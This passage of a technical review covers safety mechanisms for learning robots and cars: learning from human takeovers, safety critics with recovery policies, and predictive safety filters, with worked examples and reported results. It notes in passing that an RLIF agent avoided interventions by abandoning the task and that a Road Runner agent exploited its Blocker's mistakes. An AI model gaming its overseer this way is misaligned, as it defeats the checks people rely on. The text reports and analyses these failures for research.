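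Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted their stalled-progress threshold to human data but used a single value for all eight people. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lets a monitor request the takeover and adjusts the monitor's threshold after each completed intervention. The timing then depends less on the person's vigilance, provided the monitor detects the danger.

### Learning from the moments before a takeover

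Research on learning from takeovers grew out of DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert names the right action for the situations a learner gets into, often without being in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people who aren't in control give poor labels because they can't feel the effect of their own steering. In their version, the human takes over at will and keeps control until the danger has passed. The learner copies only what the human did during these recoveries.

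HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a safety threshold. The learner consists of several neural networks, and how much they disagree about what to do measures its doubt. The threshold is the average doubt at the moment of takeover, over the last quarter of the interventions. In simulated driving, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

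Delay can make this threshold too permissive. If doubt grows as the car drifts into danger, a slow overseer takes over at a higher level of doubt, which raises the threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe. They noted that their method is unsuitable where a human can't recognise danger and react quickly.

A learner that copies only recoveries may also get very good at recovering without learning to stay out of trouble. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, used the rest of the recording as well. Their method, which they developed further in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), learns a cost for each state and action from three kinds of evidence:

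- Steps well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost must stay below a fixed limit.
- The last steps before a takeover were bad, so their cost must exceed the limit.
- During the takeover, the human's action must cost less than any alternative.

In their experiments with a small model car, they made the bad stretch 15 steps long because the car planned 15 steps ahead, which was usually much longer than the human's reaction time. A long stretch misses fewer unsafe actions but labels more safe ones as unsafe. For the car approaching the wall, a 15-step stretch would start at 17.5 metres and include all eight unsafe actions along with seven safe ones.

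On the real model car, the method needed more data than HG-DAgger to learn a sharp turn without collisions (1,120 steps versus 560), but the resulting steering was much smoother. Spencer and colleagues also varied the strictness of a simulated overseer. An overseer that stepped in too readily kept the learner from making informative mistakes, while one that was too lax gave it almost nothing to learn from.

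Inconsistency did more lasting damage. In a racing game, they used a neural network as the overseer, and it often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. Learning was fast at first but levelled off, and more data did not help. They took this as a sign of how a novice human overseer might affect the system. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites the need for consistent interventions as a reason not to use this family of learning methods with ordinary drivers.

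### Asking the overseer afterwards

A fixed window fails when delays vary widely, because the system can't tell which of the steps in it caused the takeover. Zhu and colleagues get the missing information by asking the overseer how late each intervention was. People are poor at estimating exact delays, so the answer is one of four levels:

1. The agent made a minor mistake.
2. It made a serious one, such as a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
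3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

The takeover 2.5 metres from the wall would be rated 4, which indicates that the cause lies further back. The researchers asked their questions after each intervention, but they note that they could ask them after collecting all the data.

One approach assumes that the overseer adds up the agent's errors over a recent stretch of driving and takes over when the total exceeds a personal threshold, which the overseer's answer to a question reveals. This makes some stretches comparable. If one stretch ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3 and another passed without a takeover at a threshold of 2, the first contained more error, because its total exceeded 3 and the other's did not exceed 2. If the takeover came at a threshold of 1 and the other stretch had a threshold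 of 3, the two can't be ranked, because the more lenient overseer may have tolerated a worse stretch.

A neural network learns a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) from these comparisons. The probability it assigns to stretch *i* being worse than stretch *j* is

*P*(*i* worse than *j*) = e<sup>*C*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*C*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> + e<sup>*C*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>),

where *C* is the total cost of a stretch. Totals of 5 and 3 give 88 percent. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the known comparisons. To keep the costs realistic, the network also sees expert actions with random noise added, and has to output the size of the noise. Finally, the driving policy trains to copy the expert and to avoid costly actions everywhere. Zhu and colleagues used the cost only in training, but a safety filter could use such a cost as its danger score.

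People supervised a simulated car on a four-lane highway, at a roundabout and at a junction with an unprotected left turn. To imitate growing trust, the researchers told them to tolerate more error as the policy improved. The experiment therefore builds in delay and doesn't measure how fast real attention fades.

The comparison included HG-DAgger, Expert Intervention Learning, a cost learned only from noisy expert actions, and a cost learned partly from people's judgements of which of two clips was better. In the table, a failure means colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side of it.

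| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Junction: completed | Junction: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay ratings | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Clip comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
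| Noisy expert actions | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The highway result is convincing, though it uses the most data, over 2,200 interventions. At the junction, safety improved by about as much as results normally vary, and task completion did not improve. Other simulated cars often crashed there and blocked the road, which limited what any method could achieve.

Zhu and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning with windows of 5 and 30 steps, and it failed on every highway run. They explain that late takeovers cause the method to treat too many dangerous states as acceptable. The comparison somewhat favored their own method, since only that method received the delay ratings.

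Performance depends heavily on the quality of the ratings. When the researchers replaced the overseers' answers with the tolerance level they had requested in advance, the highway failure rate rose from 34 to 58 percent and the distance fell by about a quarter, though this was still better than any competing method. Without the training on noisy expert actions, the failure rate was 99 percent, so the timing of takeovers was not enough by itself.

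In a separate test to isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid, using equally large sets of takeovers from an automated expert. It failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

### Needless and missed interventions

Some systems skip the classifier and train the agent to avoid interventions, with a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this can leave the task badly underspecified. In its example, an overseer stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid interventions by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and an existing method called RLIF learned never to approach it.

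The geometry in the title describes how many policies minimize interventions. Each policy corresponds to a distribution *d* that gives the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. The possible distributions form a polytope, a many-sided solid. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the overseer intervenes, the intervention rate is the average of φ under *d*. This average is linear in *d*, so the policies with the fewest interventions form a face of the polytope. The face is a single point if the overseer objects to every departure from the best policy, but if the overseer objects to only one bad action, the face is large and includes many policies that avoid interventions and fail at the task.

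Pronovost and colleagues choose among these policies by penalising departures from the agent's starting policy, which is usually trained to copy demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, thus learns the task from the demonstrations and uses the interventions only for corrections, which also makes it tolerant of delay. In the lander game, RLIF succeeded in 62 percent of attempts when interventions were immediate and in 1 percent when they came 32 steps late, while RIFT stayed at 99 percent or above. RIFT brought no real improvement when the starting policy contained no information about the task beyond how to avoid interventions. All the overseers in these experiments were simulated.

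They then made the overseer unreliable. Each intervention was an emergency stop that ended the run, and in this setting stopping unnecessarily does more damage than failing to stop when needed.

If the overseer misses a fraction *p* of the necessary interventions at random, the average penalty for a dangerous action shrinks from −1 to −(1 − *p*). If the overseer misses 95 percent, the average penalty is −0.05. This signal is weak but still favors the right action, and the agent sees what happens after each missed intervention. A needless stop ends the run, so the agent learns nothing about the states that would have followed. With a 1 percent chance of a needless stop at each step, only 13 percent of 200-step runs would reach the end.

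RIFT succeeded in 95 percent of attempts even when the overseer missed 99 percent of the necessary stops. Its success rate fell to 61 percent when 99 percent of otherwise good runs contained a needless stop. The first error rate is per dangerous step, while the second is per run. If a run lasts 200 steps, the second corresponds to a needless stop on only about 2.3 percent of steps, so needless stops were even more harmful, relative to missed ones, than the two rates suggest.

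The way the software records a stop can also harm training. If it treats the stop as the actual end of the task, the agent learns to expect no reward afterward and avoids interventions above all else. In one test, this ruined the lander's performance even with no penalty for interventions. Pronovost and colleagues instead record that observation ended there, and let the agent estimate what would have followed.

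Blocking a single action, as the Atari overseers did, lets the run continue, so a needless block loses less information than a needless stop. When a classifier is trained on blocks, random misses and needless blocks bring its scores for dangerous and safe actions closer together. If an overseer misses 80 percent of dangerous actions and needlessly blocks 5 percent of safe ones, an ideal classifier would score dangerous actions at 0.20 and safe ones at 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would still separate them, but the usual threshold of 0.5 would block nothing. Engineers who calibrate a warning system on human stop signals face the same problem.

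All of this assumes that the errors are random. An overseer who trusts the robot in one kind of situation may miss every danger in those situations. The average penalty for those dangerous actions is then zero, the classifier scores them no higher than safe actions, and more data from the same overseer doesn't help. Someone has to review the recordings and correct the labels, as Saunders and colleagues did for Road Runner.

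## Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic learns from recordings in which only the failures are labeled. Training works backward from each failure to estimate how dangerous the actions that led to it were. The critic therefore doesn't need takeover labels, which show when a person reacted, possibly long after the danger began.

### Risk under the current policy

One kind of critic estimates a probability. Let *c* be 1 if state *s* is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, and suppose every run ends at its first failure. If *s* is a failure, the risk is 1. If not, the risk is whatever it will be at the next state *s′*, where the policy takes its next action *a′*. This gives

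*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ E[*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)],

where E is the average over possible next states and actions, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the score for every step that separates the action from the failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, both trained neural networks to satisfy this equation. With γ = 1, the score is the probability that the current policy ever fails after taking action *a*.

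When a safety critic discounts future failures, its score mixes up how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a crash scores 1. If the crash is unavoidable, the score is 0.5 one step before it, 0.25 two steps before and 0.125 three steps before. But a score of 0.125 could also mean a one-in-four chance of crashing at the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues used this discount in a maze task, with a blocking threshold of 0.15. At those settings, even with a perfect critic, the filter allows an action that leads to a certain crash three steps later.

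Across all the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues list for their method, the critic's score for an unavoidable crash exceeds the threshold only in the last two to eight steps. The car from the earlier examples needs more warning. If it holds its speed 10.5 metres from the wall, it crashes about 17 steps later, even with full braking from the next step on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.85, the highest in their paper, that action scores 0.06, far below the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35 that they paired with that discount factor. With γ = 0.99, it would score 0.84. But in their navigation tasks, a higher discount factor spread high scores over so many states that the critic no longer clearly separated safe states from unsafe ones.

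### Whether any escape exists

*Q*<sub>risk</sub> measures the risk of following the current policy, including its mistakes. A car 30 metres from the wall has room to stop, but if its policy never brakes, its undiscounted risk is 1. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, instead determines what the best possible policy could still avoid.

Let *l*(*s*) be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the failure set. The value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything possible to stay safe. That is either the present margin or the smallest one from the next state onwards, whichever is lower. *CrossSafe* (2026) writes this as

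*V*(*s*) = min{*l*(*s*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*s′*)}.

If *V* is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure, so the state belongs to the unsafe set.

A learning algorithm can't rely on this equation because it has false solutions. For example, a function that gives every state a value of −100 satisfies it, provided no margin is lower than that. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

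*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *l*(*s*) + γ min{*l*(*s*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*s′*)}.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the run continues. If the run stops, which happens with probability 1 − γ, only the current safety margin counts. With this discounting, each update reduces the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous value. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

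This discount can hide distant danger too. In the table, a doomed robot approaches an obstacle by a metre per step.

| Steps before crash | Margin | *Q*<sub>risk</sub>, γ = 0.5 | *V*, γ = 0.9 | *V*, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 m | 0.125 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| 0 | −0.5 m | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With γ = 0.9, the value is positive three steps before the crash, so a filter that checks only its sign would treat the robot as safe. Engineers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place.

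The critics also differ in the information they need. *Q*<sub>risk</sub> needs only a record of whether a failure happened, while *V* needs a safety margin at every step. This margin is easy to define when theYHazard is a wall, since it is the distance to the wall, but harder when a milk carton is about to tip over. Training *V* also requires finding the best escape action in every state, usually with a second neural network. If that network overlooks an escape, the critic will tend to raise false alarms. Replacing the best action with a particular policy's action gives the value of that policy, and Rao and colleagues note that the states the policy can keep safe are in general only part of the maximal safe set.

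### Three designs from 2020

SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, uses a critic to restrict the task policy's choices. It samples several actions from the task policy, discards those the critic scores above the threshold and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score, so it needs no separate backup policy. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator, and then learns a harder task with the critic in place.

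The critic must be trained on data from a policy similar to the one it will supervise. Early data come from a nearly random policy, which may do something reckless even after a careful action. A critic trained on those data would rate the careful action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of the already restricted policy. They also favoured actions that scored just below the threshold, to gather data near the boundary.

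In one simulated task, the shortest route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent fell in about 1 percent of the time while learning. It crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 but took a longer route when it was 0.05. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to run faster, a third as often as one without the critic. In a task that involved turning a cube in a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unrestricted agent did the task better.

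Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the agent stays within its risk limit throughout the second phase. The proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every harmless state has an action that leads to another harmless state. For a predictable system such as the car, this last assumption means that harm can be avoided from every harmless state.

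*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses actions that the data cover poorly. Training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for actions that are common in both. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried gets mostly the increase, so the critic overestimates its risk until the agent has more experience with it.

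*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and blocks actions whose estimate is above a threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − *f*), where γ is the discount factor, χ is the permitted failure rate and *f* is the failure rate in the previous round of training. The threshold tightens as failures increase. If *f* exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so normally no action passes and the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

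In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, this method cut failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. But the agent still failed quite a few times even with χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The agent learned about danger only from its own failures, so some were unavoidable.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the critic examples of failure before the task policy started to learn. For navigation tasks, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm lifts a block from among others without toppling any, they recorded 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained failures.

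The critic and a recovery policy train on these recordings. The task policy then starts learning, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic scores a proposed action above the threshold. All three keep learning, and the task policy trains on the actions it proposed even when the recovery policy replaced them. The critic estimates risk for the two policies combined, because together they control the robot.

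The recovery policy has two versions. One is a neural network trained to output the action with the lowest risk score. The other is a planner that simulates 5 to 15 steps in a learned model of the system and chooses the action sequence with the lowest total risk score.

The Recovery RL paper tested its method on six simulated tasks: three in which the agent navigated using its position, a maze that it saw only through camera images, and two with the robot arm and blocks. It compared the method with five earlier ones, including SQRL, and with an agent that ignored safety. Four of the five earlier methods used the same pre-trained critic, so the comparison mainly tests different ways of using the critic's score. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best method. In the block tasks, only the version with the planner performed this well.

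A surgical research robot also had to use camera images to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The ratio was three times that of the next best method. This evidence is weaker because the comparison included only one of the earlier safety methods and the agent that ignored safety, with three runs each.

The ratio of successes to failures is also an awkward measure of safety. The researchers added one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so 99 successes with one failure and 499 successes with nine failures both score 50, although someone who wants to prevent catastrophes would not consider them equal.

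Performance in the block task dropped sharply without the recorded failures, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were stopped from learning further. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. If failures were as common in that smaller set as in the full set, it contained only about 18.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy hadn't prevented the failure; otherwise, the critic had missed the danger.

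| Task | Learned network in control | Planner in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the basic block task, nearly all failures came after an alarm. On the surgical robot, no failures came after an alarm, so a better recovery policy could not have helped unless the critic had activated it. The percentages may overstate how well the critics performed, because a failure is attributed to the recovery policy even when the alarm came too late for any policy to prevent it. Discounting makes such late alarms more likely.

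Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the conflict between the two policies at the boundary can leave a robot stuck as well as make its motion jerky. This can happen when an obstacle lies between the robot and its goal, and the robot can stay stuck at the edge of the recovery zone even after training. They reduced the conflict by rewarding the task policy for imitating the recovery policy in risky states. They trained their critic on data from a random policy, the kind of data that Srinivasan and colleagues had expected to make a critic too pessimistic.

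### Where critics go wrong

A critic learns about danger from failures, which are rare. In the recordings for the block task, fewer than 2 percent of steps contained a failure. A critic that keeps training while the agent becomes safer can also forget what it learned, as the penalised Atari agents did. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists forgetting and the need for many samples among the main obstacles to guaranteeing safety with learned values.

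Errors also spread to earlier states, because both equations train the critic on its own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. If the critic wrongly scores the state two steps before the crash at 0.02 instead of 0.25, it learns a score of 0.01 instead of 0.125 for the state before that. Correct information about a crash spreads slowly, because each update moves it back by only one step.

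In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary one-step training of a safety critic with a method that uses the worst margin recorded over a random number of future steps, 100 on average. For a simulated humanoid robot on flat ground, the one-step critic gave warning for 22 percent of the time available before a failure, and the multi-step critic for nearly all of it. Removing most of the discount from the one-step method raised its figure only to 26 percent, so slow propagation through one-step updates probably explains most of the difference. When they threw balls at a physical robot, the figures were 14 percent for the one-step critic and 74 percent for the multi-step critic. They tested how well the critics predict failure under a fixed policy, but did not test recovery.

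A recovery policy can make the critic's errors more dangerous. Suppose ten actions are available and each carries a true risk of 0.4. The critic scores nine of them correctly but gives the tenth, which it has never seen, a score of 0.05. The critic's average error is only 0.035, but a recovery policy that minimises the score will always choose the tenth action, the one with the largest error. The Road Runner agent found its Blocker's mistakes through the points they earned. A recovery policy trains directly on the critic's score, so it can find such mistakes much faster.

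This may be why the learned recovery network did poorly in the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that the planner was better at compensating for errors in the critic. They also trained two critics and used the higher of the two risk estimates to avoid underestimating risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately overestimate risk for the same reason, and other critics output uncertainty estimates.

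### Measuring risk without a chosen discount

Simply removing the discount from a probability critic doesn't work well for a robot subject to random disturbances. If the robot runs forever, it will almost certainly fail at some point, so every state has a risk close to 1. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, instead measure how quickly the chance of survival declines. After many steps *t*, the probability that no failure has happened is approximately

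*P*(safe after *t* steps) ≈ *k* × ψ(*s*, *a*) × λ<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. The number λ describes the policy as a whole. If it is 0.999, the chance of survival halves about every 700 steps. The function ψ compares starting points: an action with a ψ of 1 gives twice the chance of surviving to any distant time as an action with a ψ of 0.5.

A neural network learns both quantities from the equation

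E[ψ(*s′*, *a′*)] = λ ψ(*s*, *a*),

with ψ equal to zero in the failure set. This resembles the equation for *Q*<sub>risk</sub>, but λ comes from the data, whereas an engineer has to choose γ. The equation has several solutions, and the training procedure is designed to find the one with the largest λ, which governs long-term survival. In four simulated tasks, Jang and colleagues report a better balance between reward and safety than two earlier methods that also learn from predicted violations.

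ψ also served as a filter on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The critic learned from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At every step, a policy that imitated the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the filter ranked them by ψ. In one failed run without the filter, ψ dropped when the robot gripped the bowl poorly, well before any almonds spilled.

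Choosing the action ranked tenth for safety gave better results than choosing the one ranked first. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the top-ranked actions being unlike those in the training data. They ran only 20 trials for each setting, but the result fits the idea that the best scores are partly errors. Choosing the tenth-ranked action is a rough remedy, and the rank has to suit the task. The filter also has no threshold, so it carries out one of the 50 actions even if all of them are dangerous. Jang and colleagues warn that the critic may wrongly rate unfamiliar situations as safe, and that it can overestimate safety while the policy is still learning.

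### When no safe action remains

A filter that only accepts or refuses actions has nothing useful to do once every action fails its check. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a filter for this case as well. It uses the discounted worst-case equation, with a backup network that learns the best escape action in each state. Another network, the filter itself, adjusts the task policy's action. It trains to minimise

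(change to the action)² + *w* × (shortfall in safety),

where the shortfall is how far the critic's value lies below the required margin, and is zero if the action passes. When the proposed action is already safe, the best adjustment is none. When no action passes, a large weight *w* pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm. Ideally, the chosen action's predicted harm exceeds the minimum by no more than *D*²/*w*, where *D* is the largest possible distance between two actions. The bound concerns the critic's prediction, so it offers no protection if the critic is wrong.

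Zhang and colleagues took two precautions against a flawed critic. They kept old failures and near misses in the training data to prevent forgetting. They also let the backup network control the system in some training runs, so that the critic could learn what the backup network's supposedly safe actions lead to. Without these runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98 percent in a car task and from 100 to 84 percent in a simple braking task, though the braking result varied greatly between training runs. These results support the concern that a critic can be wrong about the very actions a backup policy prefers.

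The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas representing people. While walking with the filter, it stayed out in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80 percent without a filter, and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered reward. A simpler filter, which treats the robot as a single moving point, was just as safe but yielded less reward.

In a harder version of the task, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. With the learned filter, it stayed out of the protected areas in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 84.5 percent for the best version of the simpler filter. That difference is too small to show that the learned filter is safer. In runs where every method failed, the robot intruded slightly less far on average with the learned filter than with the other methods, but the results varied too much to be confident in this advantage either.

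The robot often stayed clear of the protected area by giving up its balance, since Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall outside that area as a failure. With the same controller, a physical robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes representing a person after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues report no failure rates for these demonstrations.

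## Filters that plan a safe escape with a model of the system

A filter with a model of the system, meaning a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, can compute an escape. It rejects any action for which it can't find one. A safety critic outputs only a score, and a score that indicates safety doesn't prove that an escape exists.

Wabersich and Zeilinger called this design a predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). It builds on model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state.

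### The search for a plan

Let *f* be the model and *a*<sub>task</sub> the action that the task policy proposes. At each step, the filter searches for a plan of *N* actions, *a*<sub>0</sub> to *a*<sub>*N*−1</sub>, that minimises

‖*a*<sub>task</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>‖,

the difference between the proposed action and the first action of the plan. The plan has to meet four conditions:

- It starts in the current state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the model gives each later state: *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>).
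- Every state stays within the safety limits, and every action within what the machine can do.
- Every state and action lies in the region where the model is accurate.
- The last state, *s*<sub>*N*</sub>, lies in the final safe set, where a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever.

If a valid plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that can begin one. The rest of the plan is an escape route that the system rarely follows to the end, because the filter makes a new plan at the next step.

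Sometimes the search fails, so the algorithm has three rules:

1. Search for a plan of *N* steps. If one exists, carry out its first action.
2. If none exists, search for a shorter plan, with one step fewer for each step since the last success. The unused part of the last good plan always qualifies.
3. When nothing remains of the last good plan, the system has reached the final safe set, and the controller for that set takes over.

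### Why one plan guarantees the next

Suppose the filter has found a plan that leads through *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on to *s*<sub>*N*</sub>, and has carried out its first action, *a*<sub>0</sub>. If the model is exact, the system is now in *s*<sub>1</sub>. The remaining actions, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*N*−1</sub>, still lead safely to *s*<sub>*N*</sub>, but a full plan needs one more action, which the controller of the final safe set supplies. If this controller keeps the system inside the set, the extended plan also ends there and meets all four conditions. A plan therefore exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

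Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It requires a first plan from the starting state.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow final sets that the system can leave temporarily, as long as it stays within its limits. In their pendulum example, the set contains angles up to 30 degrees from hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the controller applies no force. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this set before it falls back. The extended plan may then end outside the set and the full search may fail, so the algorithm needs its second rule.

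### The car and the wall

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, chooses an action every half second and can brake at 5 m/s². Its final safe set contains the states where it is stopped in front of the wall with the brakes on. The task policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for one step. During that step, the car would travel 5.4 metres and reach 11.5 m/s. It would then need another 13.2 metres to stop, for a total of 18.6 metres.

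If the wall is 18 metres away, no valid plan begins with this action. The filter looks for the largest acceleration *a* that satisfies

5 + 0.125*a* + (10 + 0.5*a*)² / 10 ≤ 18,

which is about 2.5. The car still accelerates, only slightly less than the task policy wanted. If the wall is 20 metres away, the filter accepts the original 3.

Now suppose the brakes actually slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The car needs 21.9 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 3.9 metres per second even though it brakes fully from the second step on. The proof assumed that the system ends up where the model predicts, but after the first half second of braking, the car is moving at 9.5 metres per second instead of the predicted 9.

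The length of the plan matters too. From 10 metres per second, the car needs four steps of full braking to stop. A filter that planned only four steps ahead would have to brake at once, even with the wall a kilometre away, because no other plan ends with the car standing still. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, write that a longer plan or a larger final set can make such a filter less restrictive.

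### Allowing for errors in the model

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for the later steps of a plan, a technique called constraint tightening. The state *i* steps ahead may use only a fraction 1 − ε<sub>*i*</sub> of each limit, where

ε<sub>*i*</sub> = ε (1 − √(ρ<sup>*i*</sup>)) / (1 − √ρ).

The number ε sets the size of the first reduction. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could bring the system back to its plan after it drifts, with a lower value meaning a faster return. With the values chosen for the pendulum, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, an upper limit of 185 degrees shrinks to 181 degrees one step ahead and 149 degrees ten steps ahead. The limit on a planned state loosens again as that state gets closer in time, which leaves room for the prediction errors made in the meantime.

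The limits on actions shrink in the same way, so a plan never relies on full braking at later steps. As a rough version, suppose the car's filter plans with only 80 percent of the assumed braking, or 4 metres per second every second. With the wall 20 metres away, it cuts the proposed acceleration from 3 to 1.7, and the car with weak brakes stops just in time. If the brakes are as good as the model assumes, the cut was a false alarm.

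Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate model errors below some bound. If a first plan exists and, with probability *p*, the error stays below that bound at every step, then the system stays within its limits forever with probability at least *p*.

A model learned from data is usually accurate in some regions and poor in others, so the filter keeps its plans where the estimated error is small. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this in a simulation where a policy had to learn to swing a pendulum upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The policy succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the policy broke the limits while learning. The pendulum has only two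 state variables, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a complicated machine.

Other filters compute all the states that the error could produce, called a tube, and require the whole tube to stay within the limits. If the car's braking is between 4 and 5 m/s², its position is uncertain by 12.5 centimetres after half a second and by 2 metres after two seconds. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies this approach to neural-network models. It also describes the usual way to slow the tube's growth, which is to add feedback that steers the system back towards the plan.

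### Recovery when no plan exists

A gust of wind can push a system into a state from which no valid plan exists, so the filter has no action to offer just when the system needs one most. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solved this by letting a plan exceed the limits at a cost. Their filter first finds the smallest violation that any plan can achieve from state *s*:

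*h*(*s*) = min (‖ξ<sub>0</sub>‖ + … + ‖ξ<sub>*N*−1</sub>‖ + α ξ<sub>*N*</sub>).

Here ξ<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the plan exceeds the limits at step *i*, ξ<sub>*N*</sub> is how far it misses the final safe set, and α is a large weight. The filter then looks for the action closest to the proposed one among plans that stay within these amounts. This search always has a solution. If *h*(*s*) is zero, the plan needs no violation and the filter works as before.

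Permitting violations doesn't by itself guarantee a return to safety, because the total violation could stay the same from one plan to the next. To prevent this, Wabersich and Zeilinger again tighten the limits along the plan. Suppose the limits tighten by 0.004 per step and a planned state three steps ahead exceeds its limit by 0.1. One step later, the same state is two steps ahead, so its limit is 0.004 looser and the excess falls to 0.096. For plans that miss the final set, they require a function that measures by how much the plan misses it, and some available action must always be able to reduce that function's value.

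They prove that *h* then falls towards zero if the system starts within a certain region, the model is accurate and nothing else disturbs the system. This makes *h* a control barrier function, which they define as a score that is zero or less in the safe set and that some action can always lower outside it. In a simulation, a car that started beyond its limits on heading and sideways position returned to the safe set from every starting point shown.

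This kind of recovery is useful when a car can cross a limit and come back, as with a lane marking. It can't save the car with weak brakes, because the car can't undo hitting the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger also suggest training a neural network to approximate *h*, which would save computing time. But the network would then have the same weakness as a safety critic, since it could miss a real danger.

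### Model predictive shielding

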